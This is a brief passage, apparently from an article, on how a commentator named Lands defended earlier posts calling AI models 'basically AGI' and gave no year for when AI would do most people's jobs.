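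Lands came closest to a later statement that September, when he defended to Grinberg his old posts calling models basically AGI. By the standard he used there, "basic AGI" had arrived on time, and probably early. But models had already met that standard, so it doesn't show when he expects AI to do most people's jobs, and he didn't give Grinberg a year for that.
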